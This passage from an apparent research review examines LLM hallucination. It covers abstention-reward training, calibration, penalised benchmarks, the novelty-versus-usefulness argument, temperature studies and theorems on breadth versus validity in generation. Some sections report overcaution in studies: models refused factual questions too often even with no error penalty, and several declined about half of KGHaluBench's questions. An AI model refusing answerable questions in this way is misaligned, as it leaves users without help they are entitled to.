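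A prompt can only bring out behaviour that a model already has, so training on a different reward tests the incentive account more directly. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report such a test, from the early stages of their project, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They used three small and medium-sized models, Qwen3-1.7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen3-14B. They trained one version of each with a binary reward and another with a reward that deducted points for errors according to a threshold stated in the prompt. They scored both versions on two sets of factual questions, using a rule that penalised errors.

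As the incentive account predicts, the versions trained with a penalty scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. But only one of their six scores was above zero, Qwen3-14B's on the trivia set TriviaQA. In the other five cases, a program that always abstained would have done better than the model trained to abstain selectively.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with four answers and an added "I don't know" option. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and abstaining earned r points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is 2p − 1, so answering beats abstaining when p is above (1 + r)/2.

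| Reward for abstaining (r) | Implied threshold | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

Neither model abstained at r = −0.5, where abstaining has no advantage because a blind guess among four options is right 25 per cent of the time. Both abstained more at every higher reward. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall trend is too large to be chance.

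The two models differed in how well they chose which questions to decline. Before training, and without the "I don't know" option, Qwen answered 67.5 per cent of the questions correctly. If it had then declined 41 per cent of them at random, about 40 per cent of its responses would have been correct and 19 per cent wrong. The trained model gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than that, so it had some usable signal of which answers were doubtful. Granite had answered 46.8 per cent correctly before training. A model with that accuracy and no way to tell which answers are doubtful should answer everything at a threshold of 37.5 per cent and nothing at 65 per cent, which is close to what Granite learned to do. Granite did have some such signal, because about 71 per cent of the few answers it gave at r = 0 were right. With the higher reward, training removed those answers too.

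### Why the reward can fail to take hold

On open-ended mathematics problems, the same training did not teach Granite to abstain. The model answered "I don't know" on only 0.03 per cent of problems before training and on none after training with r = −0.25. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the model produces during training. Jha and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of exploration, meaning that Granite too rarely tried abstaining for the training to reinforce it.

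Terven and colleagues show that the same difficulty can cancel a penalty's effect. Their main experiments gave 1 − t points for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as the penalty L. Their training method sampled eight responses to each question and compared them with one another. If all eight are answers rather than abstentions, raising t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers every score by 0.2. The differences between the scores stay the same, so the higher penalty has no effect on training.

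Fine-tuning on examples of abstention can overcome this, but it can also reduce the number of correct answers. Jha and colleagues first trained Granite on exam questions in which they had replaced a random 30 per cent of the answers with "I don't know", then applied reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems with r = −0.5. The model now abstained on 39 per cent of problems and got 26 per cent wrong, compared with 34 per cent wrong after reinforcement learning alone. Its correct answers fell from 66 to 35 per cent. Unexpectedly, replacing the answers to questions that Granite had got wrong worked worse than replacing answers at random. The researchers suspect this was because it turned about 60 per cent of the examples into abstentions.

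Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model that adjusts to whatever threshold the prompt states. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, using an open rubric taken from Kalai and colleagues' work. For each problem, they drew a threshold at random, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for errors to match. The model learned to refuse more often, but it did so almost regardless of the threshold, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty.

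Terven and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-14B. They compared four versions of reinforcement learning, each with three random starting points, and tested them at thresholds of 65 and 85 per cent. On TriviaQA, the trained models answered between 28 and 46 per cent of questions, compared with 79 per cent for the original model given the same kind of prompt. They also got fewer of their answers wrong, 22 to 31 per cent compared with 43. But making the penalty depend on the stated threshold brought no clear gain over a fixed penalty. When the threshold rose from 65 to 85 per cent, models trained with either kind of penalty answered only about 2 per cent fewer of the questions. The differences between all four versions were small enough to be chance.

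### Estimating confidence before deciding

Results were better when researchers separated the estimate of confidence from the decision to answer. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to give an answer together with a probability p that it was right. A simple rule then withheld the answer if p was below the user's threshold. The reward was

2pv − p²

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. The formula is the average of the rewards for abstaining or answering over all possible thresholds, so the model doesn't have to learn a different policy for each one.

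On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the model trained with the new reward learned to mark its doubtful answers without giving fewer correct ones. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary training with a binary reward and 0.71 for GPT-5. Its accuracy was 39.5 per cent, compared with 36.1 per cent after ordinary training.

Terven and colleagues instead left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions, to predict whether each answer was right. They compared it with a simpler filter that used the answering model's own estimate of whether it was right, adjusted on 500 further questions. On TriviaQA, the selector let through answers to 30.9 per cent of questions, compared with 20.2 per cent for the filter, and 14.5 per cent of those answers were wrong, compared with 23.0 per cent.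 Most of the additional answers came at the 85 per cent threshold, where the filter let through only two answers out of 2,000.

The selector did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. It answered 9.5 per cent of them, and 43 per cent of those answers were wrong, so it scored below a program that always abstained. Strict grading had rejected some valid answers, but correcting a sample of the grades did not lift the score above zero.

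### What abstention costs

Every method that withholds doubtful answers will withhold some correct ones. For GPT-5, the consistency check removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 7 correct ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 and lost 10. Training Qwen-3-4B with the highest abstention reward removed 22 wrong answers and lost 20 correct ones. The Qwen-3-4B tradeoff is barely worthwhile at a penalty of 1 but clearly worthwhile at a penalty of 9. The consistency check also takes more compute, because the system calls the model three times for each question.

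*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about people, places and other entities, reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave an acceptable description for 38.8 per cent of its questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0 per cent and Gemma on 58.7 per cent, because Llama abstained far more often. But GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined between 49 and 56 per cent of the questions, which the paper describes as a severe limit on their usefulness. It recommends that a model that declines also tell the user where to find reliable information.

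A high abstention rate doesn't prove that the abstentions were needless. GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA also looked excessive, but it was wrong about nine times in ten when the prompt made it guess. To measure needless abstention, researchers have to find out what the model would have answered, and most published abstention rates don't include that information.

### Rates in late 2026

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a regularly updated test that penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without searching the web. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong, but the paper's description of the prompt mentions no exact penalty. The main score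 is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which has an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right. It differs from both the share of all questions answered wrongly and the share of answers that are wrong. A model that got 99 out of 100 questions right and the last one wrong would have a rate of 100 per cent.

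The table compares two models from the 2025 test with the top model on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures, and the last column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
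| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), 2026 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | about 13% |

GPT-5 had more than twice Haiku's accuracy and about three times its hallucination rate. When GPT-5 didn't have the answer, it usually gave a wrong one, whereas Haiku usually declined. But an answer from either model had about the same chance of being wrong. Haiku's hallucination rate was low because it seldom answered, so the rate is a poor guide to how far to trust the answers it did give.

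The best models have improved greatly since 2025, when only three of 36 models scored above zero and the highest score was 4.8. Fable 5.2 scores 67, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Most of this improvement comes from answering more questions correctly. When Fable 5.2 doesn't give a fully correct answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) and Gemini 4 Argon (High) have the lowest rates of wrong answers in such cases, at 4 per cent, followed by the small model LFM3-1.7B at 8 per cent. A low rate alone doesn't show that a model is good, because a program that declined every question would score 0 per cent.

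A comparison from September shows that the size of the penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2 per cent and a hallucination rate of 72.6 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5 had 65.4 and 63.6 per cent. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave about 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong answers. It ranks higher on accuracy alone, but the two models tie at a penalty of 1, and the older model would rank higher at a penalty of 3.

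Tests that penalise errors have also begun to count in a general ranking, as Kalai and colleagues recommended. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 per cent in the company's overall index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 per cent. This discourages some guesses, but the unusual definition of the hallucination rate can also discourage correct answers. Suppose a model gets 79 questions out of 100 right and 12 wrong, and declines 9, which adds 10.04 points to its index score. If it answered one of the declined questions correctly, its hallucination rate would rise from 57 to 60 per cent, because the 12 errors would be divided by the 20 questions it didn't get right instead of 21. The test would then add only 10.00 points. A fixed penalty for each error avoids this problem.

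### The missing fact

A better reward can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of giving a false birthday, but it can't teach the model the correct date. When Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, with the AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.70, but its accuracy stayed at about 6 per cent. They present this as evidence that calibration is a skill separate from factual knowledge, and the improvement in AUROC supports them. However, the model was still poor at deciding when to answer. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54 per cent of the questions, while always abstaining would have been right on about 94 per cent.

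Incentives also do little to prevent false answers given with no sign of doubt. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace may well do so twice in a row, and the consistency check will then miss the error. A penalty of 9 won't prevent it either if the model estimates that it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Removing such errors requires better retrieval of what the model has stored, or an outside source to check against.

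New incentives can therefore remove only the guesses that a model can recognise as guesses. For X's birthday, the even spread of probability across dates is a clear warning, so incentives could remove nearly all of the false answers. But if nobody has published the date, no reward can get the model to do better than abstain.

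## Novelty and usefulness in generated text

People ask the same language model for facts, such as a stranger's birthday, and for invention, such as a story about a made-up detective. Some researchers think hallucination begins when a model favors originality over usefulness. They take the idea from the psychology of creativity, where "originality" and "usefulness" have fairly settled meanings.

### The standard definition of creativity

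Psychologists usually require a creative idea to be both new and useful. *The dynamic componential model of creativity and innovation in organizations* (Amabile and Pratt, 2016) defines creativity as the production of novel and useful ideas. Runco and Jaeger's 2012 article "The Standard Definition of Creativity" calls the two requirements originality and effectiveness. It is the most-cited article in the *Creativity Research Journal*, according to Kim and Runco in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. Some psychologists add a third requirement. *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* models its three criteria on the rule that an invention must be new, useful and not obvious.

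In Teresa Amabile's theory of creativity, which dates from 1983, a response counts as useful if it is correct, feasible, valuable or otherwise suited to its goal. Nonsense may be new, but it suits no goal, so it isn't creative. Amabile also limits creativity to open-ended tasks, which have no single obvious solution.

Nothing in this definition makes novelty and usefulness opposites. Kim and Runco propose to score creativity with a weighted geometric mean, which can be written as

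creativity = Nʷ × U¹⁻ʷ

where N is novelty and U is usefulness, each from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on novelty. Nonsense with N = 1 and U = 0 scores 0, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5. An idea with 0.9 on both scores 0.9. The definition therefore allows an idea to be very new and very useful at once, and anyone who thinks that more of one means less of the other has to argue for it separately.

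### Mukherjee and Chang's argument

Mukherjee and Chang (2023) make that further claim about language models in *The Creative Frontier of Generative AI*. Their argument has five steps:

1. Creative output must be both novel and useful, so a generative model has to balance the two.
2. Models learn implicitly, from examples. They have no explicit rules that separate fact from fiction.
3. The line between established fact and new content is therefore blurred. Mukherjee and Chang compare a model to someone who learns a language by living abroad and begins to invent words that sound plausible but don't exist.
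4. A model that gives too much weight to novelty overrides the facts and hallucinates.
5. A model that gives too much weight to usefulness stays too close to its training text and reproduces it word for word, which they call memorisation.

They illustrate hallucination with a request for an article about underwater cities. The model might describe a corrosion-resistant building material or sea creatures that don't exist. They illustrate memorisation with a request for a unique story, which the model answers with the opening of Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. They conclude that hallucinations are "not a failure of the model, but a misdirection of emphasis".

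The paper, which also appeared in a management journal as *Managing the creative frontier of Generative AI*, argues by analogy with human creativity and reports no experiment. It doesn't identify anything in training that would make a model give novelty more or less weight. The second and third steps of its argument are sound, since pretraining text isn't labeled true or false, but its claim that too much novelty leads to falsehood and too much usefulness leads to copying is doubtful.

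### Five outputs that test the scale

If hallucination and memorisation are opposite excesses, any output should fall on a scale from one to the other, with good output somewhere in between. The table describes five outputs by three properties such a scale would have to combine.

| Output | True? | Original? | Suits the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented birthday for a real person | No | Not in any valued sense | No |
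| The claim that people use ten per cent of their brains | No | No | No |
| A fictional city in a requested story | Fiction | Yes | Yes |
| The opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, word for word | Fiction | No | Only if the user wants that passage |
| The proofs of VP ≠ VNP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Perhaps nobody had written that Kalai was born on 15 June before DeepSeek-V3 produced that date, so the statement may have been new. But it showed almost no originality, because the date was one of 365 that anyone could list. Mukherjee and Chang distinguish open-ended tasks from those with a clear path to one correct solution, and a request for a birthday is much closer to the second kind because it has a single correct answer. It is therefore odd to describe a wrong birthday as the result of too much creativity.

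The brain claim is hard to place at either end of the scale. A model that repeats it is copying its training text, which would count as too much usefulness, yet the claim is false and useless to someone who wants to know about brains. If the model states it as fact, the sentence is both memorised and a hallucination.

A fictional city can differ from everything in the training text as much as the most extravagant falsehood does, and in a requested story that difference makes it better. The scale from novelty to usefulness can include such a city only if "balance" means a lot of both, and then the two are separate measurements.

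Reciting Dickens is a failure in Mukherjee and Chang's example because the user wanted a new story, which made the recitation hardly useful rather than too useful. For a user who asks how *A Tale of Two Cities* begins, the same words are the only correct answer. The cross-entropy loss explains the recitation without reference to usefulness. If the training text repeats a passage many times, its first few words have one overwhelmingly likely continuation, and a model that matches the text will produce it.

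Memorisation is also the main protection against false birthdays. A birthday follows from no pattern, so a model has to get it from memory or an outside source. A model that memorises fewer birthdays will therefore state more false ones if it still answers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model hallucinates because it has moved too far from memorisation, and that moving back would always reduce accuracy elsewhere.

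Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, released by Anthropic and then OpenAI on 23 November 2026, show that output can be highly original without being false. This conjecture in theoretical computer science had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) describes the results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers, a sum of products like the better-known determinant but without minus signs. The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c, and OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n.

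The proofs come with code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Aaronson notes that this certifies them well beyond the usual standard for a journal article. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, considers the advance far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese newspaper report. Yet both proofs combine invention with remembered technique. From a first reading, Aaronson describes a difficult new "compression" step followed by diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book".

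The five outputs can't all be placed on a single scale. The birthday and the proofs both go beyond the training text, but only the proofs are correct. A proof follows from rules, so a program can check it without any further information about the world. Mukherjee and Chang recommend having a model generate many candidates and then select the best. This works well when there is a way to tell good candidates from bad ones, but a model with 365 candidate birthdays and no record of the right one has no basis for choosing among them.

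### New sentences without a taste for novelty

Mukherjee and Chang are right that invention and error have a common source. A language model would be useless if it gave probability only to sentences in its training text, so it has to generalise. A model that has learned how people write about boats and timetables might produce the sentence "The last ferry to the island leaves at 9.40." This new sentence would be fine in a story, but it is probably false in an answer about a real island.

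The loss treats the two uses alike, so better generalisation can produce more valid new sentences and more plausible false ones. Computer scientists have proved results about a related conflict between covering the full range of valid outputs and avoiding invalid ones.

Pretraining pushes a model to match the amount of new material in the source. It therefore penalises too much novelty as well as too little, and doesn't reward a sentence for being new.

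Post-training could in principle add such a preference, since a developer can reward whatever a program or a person can score. However, the evidence on invented references suggests that if they reflect too much emphasis on anything, it is on appearing useful. In Naboulsi's experiment, post-trained models fabricated citations much more often when the prompt asked for sources. An invented citation follows a conventional format and looks like what the user requested.

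### What temperature can and cannot change

Many people treat temperature as the control that moves a model between originality and accuracy. Before each token, the model computes a score zᵢ for every candidate i. The program turns these scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the candidates. At T = 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to total 1. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between candidates, and a high one reduces them. The formula doesn't work at T = 0, so by convention that setting means always taking the most probable token.

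The table applies the formula to three invented questions, treating each complete answer as a single token. In the first, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 70 per cent and two wrong answers 20 and 10 per cent. In the second, it gives a popular misconception 60 per cent and the truth 40 per cent. The third is the birthday question with 365 equally likely dates.

| Question | Correct at T = 2 | Correct at T = 1 | Correct at T = 0.5 | Correct at T = 0 |
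|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact mostly learned | 52% | 70% | 91% | 100% |
| Popular misconception | 45% | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| Stranger's birthday | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% on average |

Lowering the temperature helps when the right answer is the most probable one and the errors come from random sampling. It makes errors more common when a false answer is the most probable. It does nothing for the birthday, because equal probabilities stay equal when the program raises them all to the same power. At T = 0, the program has to break a tie between the dates. Real models rarely give dates exactly equal probabilities, but a small difference doesn't help much. If one date were 10 per cent more likely than each of the others, the program would always choose it and would still be wrong 99.7 per cent of the time.

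But the false date would be the same on every run, which can make it look more reliable and would defeat the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination in industrial use, likewise notes that a lower temperature reduces variation between runs but can't prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the model's parameters.

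### Experiments on temperature

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes creativity and factuality as "fundamentally at odds" in text generation. It argues that raising the temperature increases creative diversity but reduces reliability. Experiments support parts of this, but the effects are often small, and "creativity" means something different in almost every study.

In an early test, reported in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from nearly 0 to 2. Thirty-six people each rated five of the stories on how novel and how typical they were compared with the model's most predictable story, how well they held together, and how easy they were to follow.

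On a five-point scale, novelty ratings rose by about 0.31 points per unit of temperature, or roughly 0.6 points over the whole temperature range. Stories also became harder to follow, by about 0.24 points per unit. Temperature had no significant effect on how typical the stories were or how well their sentences connected. When the researchers compared the meanings of 100 stories per temperature, the ranges overlapped heavily. They concluded that a higher temperature makes variety more likely in a small sample but doesn't expand the range of what the model can write. The study used one prompt and a model that is now old, and the raters agreed only moderately. It also didn't measure false statements, because the stories were fiction.

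He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) measured creativity and error together in *Shakespearean Sparks*. They gave four Llama models trivia questions with at least three accepted answers and collected 50 responses to each question. Their hallucination score was the share of wrong responses, and their creativity score was the number of different correct answers. In Llama 3 8B, both scores rose as the temperature increased from 0.6 to 1.0.

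This is a real trade-off between variety and accuracy. Spreading probability over more answers will tend to bring in more correct ones and more wrong ones. But a third correct answer to a trivia question is not an original idea, and a question with one right answer could never get a creativity score above 1. The finding that "creativity always comes with hallucination" depends heavily on how creativity is defined.

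Other studies looked at accuracy alone. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, took 1,000 questions from each of three collections that a model had answered correctly at T = 0, and asked each one ten times at temperatures up to 2. Accuracy fell steadily in all five models, and the smaller Llama models lost more than 60 per cent of it in some cases. But because the sample included only questions answered correctly at T = 0, accuracy started at its maximum and could only fall. The sample excluded questions like the misconception in the table, where a higher temperature sometimes produces the correct answer. The experiment therefore measures how reliably models keep giving correct answers as the temperature rises, and it overstates how much a higher temperature would reduce accuracy on questions in general.

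Without that selection, temperatures between 0 and 1 seem to matter much less. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about rare facts for which reliable sources give conflicting answers. Mother Teresa's date of birth, for example, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. A complete response had to include every documented answer and nothing false, so it required both range and accuracy. The best of 32 models managed this on 52.4 per cent of the questions. In the four models tested at both T = 0 and T = 1, the share of complete responses changed by no more than 0.46 percentage points, which was not significant.

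Results are similar when the model has a text to work from. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models' answers by their similarity to reference answers, and most models' scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between T = 0 and T = 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose score on one set of questions fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

A much larger study appears to contradict the usual advice. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, had 35 open models answer questions about supplied documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some questions were about people or things that the documents never mention, so any specific answer was a fabrication. A temperature above 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53 per cent of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0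 can increase hallucination for most models.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the comparison sets three higher temperatures against one. If temperature made no difference, one of the three would do best about 75 per cent of the time, and T = 0 about 25 per cent. T = 0 did best in 47 per cent of the comparisons. Roig's data do show, however, that the choice of model matters much more than temperature. With shorter documents, and even with each model at its best temperature, Llama 3.1 70B fabricated answers to 49.5 per cent of the questions about absent information, and GLM 4.5 Air to only 3.4 per cent. The two were about equally good at finding facts that were present, at 90 and 91 per cent.

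### Reducing hallucination without reducing novelty

If novelty caused hallucination, methods that reduce hallucination should also make output less original. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) initially expected this loss of originality in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* They tested three methods for reducing hallucination on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, which wrote computer programs and stories. For programs, they measured originality as the share of programming techniques absent from a set of human solutions. For stories, they measured the variety of word sequences.

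| Method | How it works | Effect on originality |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts a response, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises | Mostly increased, by up to about 12.5% |
| Decoding by Contrasting Layers | The program subtracts predictions made in an early layer of the model from those made in a later one | Mostly reduced, by up to about 8% |
| Retrieval-Augmented Generation | The program adds relevant documents to the prompt | Little consistent change (programs only) |

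None of the methods had much effect on whether the programs worked or the stories met their requirements. The researchers found that strengthening certain layers could raise originality without reducing these measures of quality.

The results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between originality and accuracy, but they are not conclusive. Most of the changes were only a few per cent. The measure for programs counts an unusual technique even if the program fails, so it measures novelty but not usefulness. Banerjee and colleagues also relied on earlier evidence that the methods reduce hallucination, instead of measuring false statements in the same outputs. Still, the increase under Chain of Verification is hard to explain if checking for errors always makes a model rely more on what it has memorised.

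### When it is unclear whether the user wants facts

The best defence of Mukherjee and Chang's account is that the right balance between novelty and usefulness depends on the request. They say that when a user needs facts, a model should keep to the truth in its training examples instead of inventing its own. In their example, an imaginary building material would suit a novel about underwater cities but not an engineering report. A request for "an article" could call for fact or fiction, and a model that misjudges it may present fiction as fact.

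Claude 3.5 Haiku's behavior gives some support to this idea. When given only an unfinished sentence about Michael Batkin, the model made up the ending "pickleball", but when a user asked which sport he plays, it declined to answer. It had the same information about Batkin both times, so the difference came from the kind of text each prompt called for.

Models still hallucinate when a request is clearly factual, though, which suggests that misjudged requests don't cause most factual hallucinations. The prompt for Kalai's birthday was clearly factual, since it asked for a date only if the model knew it. On SimpleQA, four leading models still gave too many wrong answers when told to answer only if they were more than 75 per cent confident. Misjudgement is a more plausible cause when a request falls between fact and fiction, as with speculative articles or advertising copy, but none of these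 experiments measures how often it happens.

Mukherjee and Chang suggest two remedies that fit such cases. Users could set the balance between novelty and usefulness, and a "novelty index" could show how far each output departs from the training data. A setting that favors facts would help with the underwater city, but it would help with a stranger's birthday only if it made the model decline to answer.

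The index's results would depend on whether it compared wording or claims. An index of wording would probably rate "Kalai was born on 15 June" as unoriginal, because the training text contains many similar sentences. An index of claims would work better, since it could flag that nothing in the training data supports that date. But it would also flag the proofs of VP ≠ VNP for the same reason, and it would not flag the claim that people use ten per cent of their brains.

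## The trade-off between breadth and validity

A program that answers every request with "I am a language model" never states a falsehood. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses this example to show that a model can easily avoid errors if its outputs barely vary. A useful model also needs breadth, the ability to produce the whole range of valid outputs. Researchers call a failure of breadth mode collapse, a term from work on an older kind of generative model. Validity and breadth are the nearest formal counterparts of usefulness and novelty in Mukherjee and Chang's account, although creativity isn't part of the mathematics.

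### A game with an unknown language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, treat generation as a game between an adversary and an algorithm. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all even numbers. Both players have the same list of candidate languages, which may be endless. (Mathematicians call a collection countable if such a list can contain all of it.) The game has three rules:

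1. The adversary secretly picks a target language, K, from the list.
2. At each step the adversary reveals a string from K. The order is free, but every string in K must turn up eventually.
3. The algorithm then outputs a string of its own. Nobody tells it whether that string is in K.

The algorithm wins if, from some step onwards, it outputs only strings from K that the adversary has not yet revealed. Before that it may make any finite number of mistakes. Kalavasis and colleagues take K to represent the facts of the world, so a string outside K is a hallucination.

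In an older version of the game, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the algorithm has to name the target language. Gold proved that this is impossible in general, and Dana Angluin later showed that it is possible only for very limited collections. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation, by contrast, is possible for every countable collection.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), a follow-up paper, gives a simple example. The candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set "i and above". If the adversary has revealed 5, 9 and 6, the algorithm can safely output 10, because every candidate that contains 9 also contains 10. The algorithm never makes a mistake if it always outputs a number larger than any revealed so far.

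Naming the language is much harder. Suppose the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. The algorithm must at some point guess "0 and above", since that may be the target. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the algorithm guesses "−1 and above", then reveals −2, and so on forever. Over the whole infinite sequence the adversary reveals every integer, so the target is the set of all integers, and the algorithm has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

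### Staying valid by narrowing the output

Most collections have no rule as simple as going above the largest number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain why an algorithm cannot rely on working through the list and assuming that each candidate is the target until a revealed string contradicts it. If an early candidate contains all of K and other strings too, no string from K will ever contradict it, and the algorithm may keep producing the extra strings, which are invalid.

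Their own algorithm therefore looks for narrower candidates. At step t it considers the first t candidates and discards any that lack a revealed string. A remaining candidate is critical if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. The algorithm then outputs a new string from the last critical candidate.

This works because the algorithm eventually discards every candidate before K that doesn't contain all of K. There are finitely many of these, and each lacks some string that the adversary must eventually reveal. Once they are gone, K lies inside every remaining candidate before it, so K is critical and stays critical. Any critical candidate further down the list lies inside K. Once t is also large enough for the algorithm to consider K, the last critical candidate is therefore either K itself or a part of K, and every string in it is valid.

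But the algorithm can't tell when it has reached this point, so it keeps moving to narrower candidates. In one invented example, each candidate language consists of all multiples of some power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) plus any finite set of other positive integers, and the target is the set of all positive integers. However many numbers the adversary has revealed, they could all be extras in a much sparser language.

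| Numbers revealed | A candidate that still fits | Long-run share of the positive integers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 and all multiples of 4 | 25% |
| 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 and all multiples of 32 | about 3% |
| 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 and all multiples of 1,024 | about 0.1% |

If the order of the list and the adversary's timing are unfavourable, the algorithm moves through candidates like these. It never runs out of valid new numbers, but the share of the target that it produces falls towards zero. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared the algorithm's early, overly broad guesses to hallucination and its later, narrower ones to mode collapse. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid the narrowing.

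### Why valid examples are not enough for full breadth

Kalavasis and colleagues answered this question for a strict definition of breadth. In their version, the training data Sₙ consists of n independent random draws from a source that gives every string in K, and no other string, a positive probability. Let supp(Gₙ) be the set of strings that the trained generator has any chance of producing, and let K \ Sₙ be the valid strings that were not in the training data. Their two requirements are

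consistency: Pr[supp(Gₙ) ⊆ K \ Sₙ] → 1 as n grows

breadth: Pr[supp(Gₙ) ⊇ K \ Sₙ] → 1 as n grows

A generator that meets both can eventually produce every unseen valid string and nothing else.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the collection must be too hard for any algorithm to identify the target in the original game, which is true of most interesting collections. Second, a procedure must exist that determines, for any string, whether the generator could produce it. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such a procedure exists for every generator that produces one token at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each. This includes today's language models, even when they call other programs. Under these conditions, no generator can have both consistency and breadth. If one did, an algorithm could identify the target language by comparing the generator's possible outputs with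 the candidates, and Gold and Angluin's results rule that out.

The follow-up paper removes the condition on the generator and proves that, in the original game, full breadth is possible only for collections whose languages an algorithm can identify. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Charikar and Pabbaraju had already constructed one collection for which no generator can achieve full breadth.

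The integers show why. If the target is "0 and above", a successful generator must eventually be able to produce every unseen number from 0 upwards and none below. The adversary waits until it can, reveals −1, waits until the generator covers "−1 and above", and so on. The target is again the set of all integers, yet at infinitely many moments the generator can't produce any number below the smallest one revealed, so it misses infinitely many valid strings. It therefore fails even under approximate breadth, a standard that allows it to miss any finite number of strings. Approximate breadth is possible for some collections where full breadth isn't, but not for the regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

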